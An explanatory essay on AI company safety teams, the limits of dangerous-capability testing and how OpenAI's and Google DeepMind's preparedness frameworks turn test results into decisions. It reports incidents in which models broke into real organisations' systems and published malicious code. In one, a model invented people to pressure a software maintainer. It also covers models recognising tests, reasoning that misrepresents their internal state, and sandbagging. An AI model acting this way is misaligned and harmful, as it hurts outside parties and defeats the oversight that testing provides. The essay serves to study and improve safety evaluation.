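In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job, but noted that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. That could matter if, for example, a model's hacking skills made it easier for it to escape the controls meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons.

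So closing a team does not necessarily mean losing safety work, and the effects varied. OpenAI probably did lose some research when Superalignment ended, because the team had lost its leaders and, by Leike's account, had already been short of compute. Closing AGI Readiness mainly removed a group whose job was to tell the leadership unwelcome things. Mission Alignment did not test models or build protections, so its closure is little evidence about OpenAI's technical capacity. It is too early to judge the Preparedness changes.

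Safety work can also shrink while the teams remain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left by August. He described the losses as "people sort of individually giving up". This was one former employee's count, and it doesn't include anyone OpenAI hired later. Safety work can also grow while teams are being reorganised. OpenAI introduced its costly new monitoring in the same summer as the disputed reorganisation. Figures for staff, compute and testing time over several years would be better evidence of how much safety work a company does than the names of its teams.

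Personal explanations account for some of this. One source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described that summer's wider executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders before the company went public. But shortages of time and compute came up under different safety leaders, and Chen himself linked the growing demands on safety to faster training and release. By the replacement test, this suggests a structural cause, although the evidence comes largely from one company and from people who left it unhappy.

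### Challenger, Boeing and the banks

Older industries have much longer experience with employees whose job is to object. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait. The forecast was colder than for any earlier launch, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work properly. NASA officials attacked the evidence. Thiokol's managers then met privately, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation over the engineers' objections. The senior officials who gave final approval to launch never heard about the dispute. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

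The engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally the company had to show that it was safe. They had little time and presented their data badly. A presidential commission later compared all the earlier flights and found O-ring damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody presented that comparison at the meeting. A safety team with an ambiguous test result and a few days before a release could easily end up in the same position.

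In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch the shuttle back through years of earlier flights. Engineers first treated O-ring damage as a departure from the design. When the shuttle came back safely, they analysed the damage, found a margin of safety and accepted it. Slightly worse damage then seemed like a small step from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that people mostly followed the rules, and that production pressure had shaped what they considered reasonable. Critics think this is too lenient on managers who overrode a direct warning. Both views can be partly right, since years of small concessions may explain why the warning sounded weak without excusing the people who dismissed it.

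It can be hard to tell this kind of drift from learning while it is happening. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days past its policy's three-month deadline. It said the extra time had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The policy also required tests to give warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute short of a threshold, and Anthropic had not designed some of its tests to do this. Since its methods could not support such precise predictions, it replaced the number with a more general requirement. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and both changes may have been sensible. But the shuttle engineers also had a technical reason for each concession, so a reviewer should look at the whole series of changes as well as the latest one.

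Some Boeing employees had more than advisory power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised them to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf, while Boeing still paid them. After two crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision, but it does show that not all of these employees felt independent despite their legal authority.

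The House committee also found that four of the authorised employees knew about a 2012 simulator test and did not tell the FAA about it. In the test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the software later involved in both crashes, activated by mistake. The pilot judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing has since reorganised the system to protect the authorised employees better. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 found fewer opportunities for retaliation, but said that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the ranking that decided whom to furlough. An AI company that wants an independent safety officer would therefore need to settle who sets that person's pay, as well as who can dismiss them.

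The Challenger and Boeing cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often internal safety staff succeed. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli avoided that problem in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) by comparing 74 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, ranked among its five best-paid executives and earned more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included independent directors with banking experience.

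Banks with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares lost less on their worst days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences in how cautious banks are.

The study still doesn't prove that stronger risk managers caused the lower risk, because nobody assigned them to banks at random. If a bank's directors became more cautious, they might promote its risk officer and cut its risky lending at the same time, without the promotion causing the cut. The results do count against the view that internal risk staff never make a difference. They are encouraging but indirect evidence about AI companies, because banks have regulators, deposit insurance and a long record of losses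 from which to estimate risk. A bank's shareholders also suffer when its loans go bad, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company.

### Whether concerned researchers should stay

People who accept that safety teams have limited power still disagree about whether to work on them. The main argument for staying is that only employees can routinely study a model while it is being trained, and many protections have to go into the company's own systems. Another is that if a careful researcher leaves, the company may hire someone less careful, or nobody.

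People who favour leaving reply that safety staff also help the company compete. Safety staff make its products more reliable and reassure customers and legislators, and competition may push the company to use part of any safety advance to move faster. Employees also can't speak freely, as Brundage found. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they broke an exit agreement by criticising the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and after press reports OpenAI dropped the threat and Altman apologised. Anthropic now promises not to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

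The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most persistent critics. Each departure from a safety team may be reasonable for the person who goes, but together they can leave a team that seldom objects. Hirschman also saw that the possibility of leaving gives complaints more force. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023 when they threatened to resign, although they used their power to bring back a chief executive, not to slow the development of a model. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development tried to exert influence together without resigning.

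Whether safety staff should stay at a company probably depends on their job. A researcher who builds monitoring for unreleased models can do little of that work elsewhere, and has good reason to stay while the company provides enough compute and time. Someone who advises on whether the company should go ahead at all has much less reason to stay if the leadership stops listening, and may achieve more by speaking publicly. Brundage, who worked mainly on policy, left to work independently. Leike, a technical researcher, moved to Anthropic, which gave him access to frontier models again but also strengthened a competitor in the race.

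A resignation after a release can't stop that release, though it may warn outsiders about the next one. Researchers have more influence if they agree beforehand on what would make them resign, such as a launch without the tests they consider essential, and tell management while it can still change its plans. The threat matters only if the company would struggle to replace them, and it would be strongest if several people in different teams made it together.

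## What safety tests can show about a dangerous model

Even a safety team with plenty of time and a veto has to find out whether a model is dangerous. Suppose the team asks Heron to break into a simulated company network, and Heron succeeds. If the scoring was right and Heron had not memorised the solution, the team knows that Heron has the ability. If Heron fails a hundred times, the team knows much less, because Heron may lack the ability, or the instructions, tools or time limit may have held it back.

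### Why a model may do more than its tests found

Testers can't be sure they have drawn out a model's best performance. Performance depends on how they word a task, which tools they supply, how many attempts they allow and how much computing power they use on each. The model may also refuse the task or deliberately underperform. There is always another approach to try, so testers stop when they run out of time or ideas, but millions of people can keep trying after the model is released.

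Even well-equipped testers face practical limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. In 100 simulated scenarios, they gave each model a hacking exercise with a defined target and recorded whether it attacked anyone else, for example by sending malicious code to an unrelated software project. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, so longer runs might have revealed more attacks.

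A good result can also go out of date as developers and customers connect the model to new tools and give it more time to work, or as further training adds abilities. A low score may reflect obstacles that the next model will overcome, so Järviniemi and colleagues also examined why models held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
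|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

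GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 got the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did try to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the increase.

Test tasks can differ from real use in important ways. Asking a model what it would do is quick and cheap, but an agent at work has to act, often after hours of failed attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated, in simulation, the moment when Claude Mythos 5 was about to attack a software maintainer during an earlier test. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, the model usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds, so it would have scored well on a safety test made up of questions.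 But even after 16 additions, it still attacked in every run when they let it carry on with the task.

### The rule of three

Some dangers depend on what a model tends to do, such as whether it stays within the limits of its task. Testers can measure these tendencies by running many trials and counting the failures. If they find none, they can still calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails.

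Let p be the chance that Heron fails on any one use, and suppose the team runs n independent trials that resemble real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

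p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on Heron's failure rate is about 0.3%. If people use Heron a million times a day, that allows for up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 1,000 trials can't establish that. If Heron failed once in every 100,000 uses, 1,000 trials would show no failures 99% of the time, and users would still see about ten failures a day.

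The team would need about three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day. That may be feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but it is much harder for long tasks. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests that took roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Three million runs of that length would take at least 30 million hours of model time.

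Whether 3,000 failures a day would be tolerable depends on how serious each failure is. Rude replies at that rate would be a nuisance, but a single successful attack on a power grid could be a disaster. The calculation also assumes that users don't go looking for failures. Someone who wants help with a weapon will try one wording after another and needs only one to work.

### When a model recognises the test

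The rule of three doesn't hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the trials then no longer resemble real use. The trials may not be independent either. If they all contain the same giveaway, such as an unconvincing copy of a website, the model may pass them all for the same reason.

Suppose Heron recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only about 100 of the 1,000 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to 3%, which allows for up to 30,000 failures a day. If Heron recognises every test, the trials set no upper bound.

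Testers don't know how often a model suspects a test, and different ways of estimating it give different answers. In the UK study, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was such a test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model can also suspect a test without writing it down. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5 and showed much more awareness of the test, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of the test.

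Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked outsiders more readily because it thought nobody real could be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. The attacks broke the task's limits even inside the simulation, and Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real people. Bad behaviour is therefore still a warning when a model recognises the test, but passing such a test is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

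*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for UK AISI, found that models are also becoming harder to monitor. Watching them in use may therefore not compensate for weak tests.

### Measurement falling behind capability

METR measures a model's ability partly by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it had only a rough guess of how long a person would need. If a framework had required stronger protections at a time horizon of 24 hours, this measurement could not have settled whether Opus 4.6 needed them.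 It did show fairly clearly that the model had passed five hours, so a test with few tasks hard enough for a model can still give a useful minimum.

When most tasks are too easy, the result depends more on how analysts process the data. Later that month, METR reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

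METR responded by adding harder tasks. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models six months later would handle tasks about three times as long. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. The report's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Just timing ten people on one 27-hour task takes 270 hours of skilled work, and a good test needs many tasks.

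According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these than on coding. A program can check whether code works, but people have to decide whether a proposed research direction is good, and they may disagree. Much of an AI researcher's work requires this kind of judgment.

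This is a problem for thresholds that concern AI research. Anthropic's policy included a threshold for models able to automate the work of one of its junior researchers, because such models could speed up the development of more capable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out this threshold had become more subjective than it wished. More access does not necessarily remove the uncertainty. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let outside researchers see a great deal of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its work. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

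When safety tests can't distinguish between two versions of a model, developers are likely to choose on other grounds. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. The first was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left these exercises out of the second version's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and penalised that version for asking users unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much easier to work with, and Anthropic chose it.

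After later experiments, Anthropic concluded that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake and had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Other careful people with the same test results could easily have made the same choice, because the gain in usability was clear while the loss in safety was uncertain.

### Tests that reached real systems

Tests of dangerous abilities can also do damage. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that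 the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

The incidents differed in how the models responded to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations in its July account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

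In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and said the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken the internet for a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had acted recklessly. It still found that they had pursued only the tasks it had given them and had not tried to hide anything. Its pre-release tests had not warned of behaviour this serious. None of them had combined conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

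UK AISI, by contrast, allowed internet access on purpose. Its staff wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with these models, so they also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026. In ten of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible in the tenth case.

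In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. One agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those runs were not independent trials, so the rule of three does not apply to them.

UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It attributed the behaviour to several causes, including the difficulty of the task and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions that led the model to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. But the model also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. The institute's general security monitoring, rather than a system designed to watch the test, detected the problem when data began leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff had earlier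 judged open internet access an acceptable risk and, by the institute's account, did not reconsider soon enough as models improved.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI's faulty test boundaries looked like mistakes that a more careful engineer would have caught, and carelessness does partly explain these cases. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. But similar failures in five organisations with different staff probably have a common cause as well. Commercial rivalry is unlikely to explain UK AISI's choices, because it sells no models. A more likely cause is that testers, to find out the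 most a model can do, remove its filters, give it powerful tools and set it hard problems before they know what it is capable of. Safety margins that were adequate for one generation of models can then be too small for the next.

The obvious remedy is to close off the tests, and UK AISI has partly done so. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Tighter internet access and live monitoring then allowed most testing to resume after about two months, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But closing off tests makes them somewhat less realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments entirely in simulation so that nobody could get hurt, and GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were fake. Testers can reduce this conflict between safety and realism by building better simulations, or by allowing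 access only to the few outside services that a task needs, but both will get harder as models become more capable.

### Acting on uncertain results

Defenders of testing can point out that a company doesn't need certainty before it acts. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and with filters to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections under its policy, though it had not established that it was. Early evidence about Astra also contributed to OpenAI's slowdown in 2026. If a developer adds protections when test results are unclear, the weakness of tests becomes much less dangerous, though the developer also adds some protections that it didn't need.

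Tests can guide improvements even when they don't show how often a model will fail in the real world. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built scenarios in which a model might rationalize breaking the rules, and scored its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. It then continued training one partly trained model in two ways. The version given more exercises in respecting limits averaged about 2.8, while the version that became Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The scores don't show how many harmful acts to expect per million uses, but they gave Anthropic a reason to put more of those exercises into its training. Anthropic also made the scenarios from the summer's incidents a standard part of its pre-release tests.

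Investigators can learn more by combining several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic did when it revised its account of the PyPI incident. On its own, Mythos 5's written reasoning suggested an honest mistake, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers restarted the run from several points with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown single outputs from the run without the preceding events, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly supported the view that its written statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

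Each of these methods can mislead in a different way, so their agreement is more convincing than a thousand more runs of one test. However, about six weeks passed between Anthropic's first public account and its revised one, even though its researchers knew which runs to investigate. A safety team checking a new model has to look for a failure that hasn't happened yet, and may have only days to do it.

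## How a preparedness framework turns a test result into a decision

Developers have to act on test results even when the results are this uncertain, and their preparedness frameworks set out how. The process has seven steps: choosing threats, setting capability thresholds, testing, selecting protections, judging the remaining risk, deciding, and revising the rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both leave room for judgment at every step.

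### Choosing threats and setting thresholds

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or as cheaply with the tools of 2021. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

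It is practical to insist on measurement, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can test for it. But this can leave a plausible and severe threat without a threshold because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI lists several such threats for further research, including a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown. The list also includes nuclear weapons, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

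The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI argued that many of the risks from persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that other company policies cover the rest. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that no society-wide solution could cope with a model at the Critical level of persuasion described in the first version. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, though the company calls it exploratory.

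Even one company's documents can differ on which risks they cover and what counts as severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers manipulation and sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the preparedness framework does, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Under the preparedness framework, the Safety Advisory Group approves the analysis of how each tracked threat could unfold, and the chief executive has the final say on changes to the list of tracked threats.

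OpenAI sets two thresholds in each category.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
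| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineering assistant in 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

Words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them. The Critical level for self-improvement is more precise. OpenAI will treat AI research as fully automated if it has an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or if a generation of progress takes one-fifth as long as it did in 2024 (for example, four weeks) for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator. If staff waited three months to confirm it, the company would go through about three more generations of models in that time.

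Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added lower ones, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Staff therefore have to estimate how much harm attackers would do with the model, whereas OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold depends only on what the model can do. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

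### From a test score to a set of protections

In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether OpenAI's framework applies to a model. Staff then compare the automated test results with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a dangerous capability. The biological tests, for example, cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. The group weighs the scores with other evidence, then either decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or a review by outside experts.

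Google DeepMind does a full assessment of a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, though it can make exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version gets a full assessment only if its abilities have grown materially and staff believe the growth could undermine the earlier case for its safety. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and plan a response. They usually add protections, but they may instead change the alert threshold if they judge the model still far from the critical level. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' published documents, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

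If a model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds, staff list the plausible ways it could lead to severe harm and choose protections for each. To show that they have guarded against malicious users, they can argue that users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch people who do, or that only trustworthy people have access. To show that the model won't cause harm on its own, they can argue that it can't act independently enough to do so, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that people and other AI systems would stop it in time, or that it can't access the systems it would need.

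For each protection, staff also choose how to measure its effectiveness and what result is good enough. OpenAI gives examples of suitable methods but no pass marks, so the people who write the safeguards report have considerable freedom. The requirements also vary by category. A model with High cybersecurity capability needs protections against its own misbehavior before the company uses it internally on a large scale. The guideline for High self-improvement capability lists only security controls, which mainly protect the model from theft and tampering.

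### Accepting the remaining risk and changing the rules

OpenAI's protections must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the company gives no figure for "sufficiently". Two members of the Safety Advisory Group could agree that a release carries a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year but disagree about whether that is acceptable, and the framework has no standard for settling the disagreement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early and generally favorable review of the framework's structure, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards state no level of assurance.

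Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of risk and gives no figure either. Its staff may consider how effective the protections are, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rivals already offer. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. For models that people could misuse, Google DeepMind requires this judgment before external release but not before internal use or further development. OpenAI's Critical level does not exempt internal use or further development.

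OpenAI's advisory group is supposed to make its recommendations to the chief executive as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. At Google DeepMind, "the appropriate governance function" makes the final decision. The company does not identify this body, so outsiders can't tell whether it consists of safety specialists, product executives or both.

OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. The advisory group recommends changes and the chief executive decides whether to adopt them, as they do for a release. The chief executive can therefore accept a model's risk under the existing rules or approve new ones, although the board can reverse either decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* linked the rewrite that began in August 2026 to models approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI had not published the new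 version by early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, about one every eight months.

### When the results cannot rule out a threshold

Suppose OpenAI's staff test whether Heron has reached the High level for cybersecurity by setting it 40 hacking exercises, with a 50% success rate as the indicative threshold. Heron succeeds in 16, or 40%. With so few exercises, chance could have raised or lowered the score considerably, and the 95% confidence interval for Heron's true success rate runs from 26% to 55%. The staff therefore can't tell from this test whether Heron's true rate is above the threshold.

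What happens next depends on the burden of proof, meaning which conclusion stands when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Rule | Successes at which Heron counts as High | Result with 16 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold unless the test shows otherwise | 27 or more | Release without new protections |
| Go by the score alone | 20 or more | Release without new protections |
| Above the threshold unless the test rules it out | 14 or more | Protections before release |

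If Heron succeeds 14 to 26 times, the test can't show whether it has reached the threshold, so the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof. With 400 exercises, this range would shrink from 35–65% to about 45–55%. But a larger test would only reduce the effect of chance, and OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the staff thought better tools could add ten percentage points to Heron's success rate, they could rule out its reaching the threshold only if it had succeeded nine times or fewer.

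How strong the evidence must be to justify protections depends on what they cost and how much harm they would prevent. Suppose protections for Heron would cost $100 million, and that without them a model above the threshold would do $10 billion of harm on average. If the protections would prevent all of this harm, they are worth their cost once the chance that Heron is above the threshold exceeds 1%. Waiting for proof that a model is above the threshold makes sense only when protections cost nearly as much as the harm they would prevent.

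The company may disagree because it would bear only part of the harm. If its share were 5%, or $500 million, the protections would be worth their cost to it only when the chance exceeded 20%. Its executives and an outside critic could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on whether Heron needs protecting. Their interests differ even more at the Critical level, which can call for a halt to development. If a halt cost $1 billion, society would gain from it at any chance above 10%, even if the harm were no greater than before, but a company that bore only $500 million of the harm would never gain from it.

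OpenAI's preparedness framework sets no burden of proof for this step. If the automated tests don't reach their indicative thresholds, the advisory group "may conclude" that the model is below High. Under that wording, if Heron has 16 successes, the group could clear it or ask for a deeper study. OpenAI has sometimes been more cautious than the wording requires. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was treating Astra this way for the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had led the company to conclude that Astra did meet the threshold. But these decisions don't oblige OpenAI to be as cautious next time.

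Google DeepMind has written the cautious rule into one of its lower thresholds. A model reaches this threshold if it can reason well enough to understand its situation and evade basic oversight, to the point that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Inconclusive evidence is therefore enough to reach the threshold. The company then has to assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal uses. The company's critical levels for misuse don't include the "cannot rule out" wording.

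Once Heron counts as High, the advisory group can recommend release only if it is confident in the protections. Uncertainty then counts against Heron, whereas before it could have counted in Heron's favor. The decision about those 16 successes therefore strongly affects the rest of the process.

### Two studies of the written frameworks

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly the framework pushes OpenAI to act. Coggins and colleagues borrowed a method from research on how objects make some actions easier and others harder. In the method's terms, a stop sign "requests" that drivers stop, but a locked gate "demands" that they stop, because they can't drive around it. They asked whether each relevant passage demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or refuses an action by OpenAI's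 leadership, its Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk.

Coggins and colleagues found that the framework doesn't require testing in any of the 24 categories. It requests some testing in three, requests only research in another three, and only allows testing in the other 18. The leadership chooses who does the testing and how much money they get. The only thing the framework rules out is the advisory group blocking the leadership's decisions. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

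This seems correct as a description of the text, but it is less damning than it sounds because the standard is so strict. The study counts something as a demand only if nobody can get around it. Almost any voluntary policy would fail that test, even one a company had followed faithfully for ten years. The count of 24 categories is also a somewhat unfair measure for a document about severe harm, because the list includes toxic content and unequal performance across groups. OpenAI tests for some of these under other policies, as the study acknowledges. The finding about the leadership's powers matters more, because it applies to the risks the framework is meant to cover.

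In a broader comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A company that wrote "we may consider" got less credit than one that wrote "we will". The four groups of criteria count equally towards the total.

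| | Median of 12 companies | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 22% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 38% | 27% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 33% | 20% | 54% |

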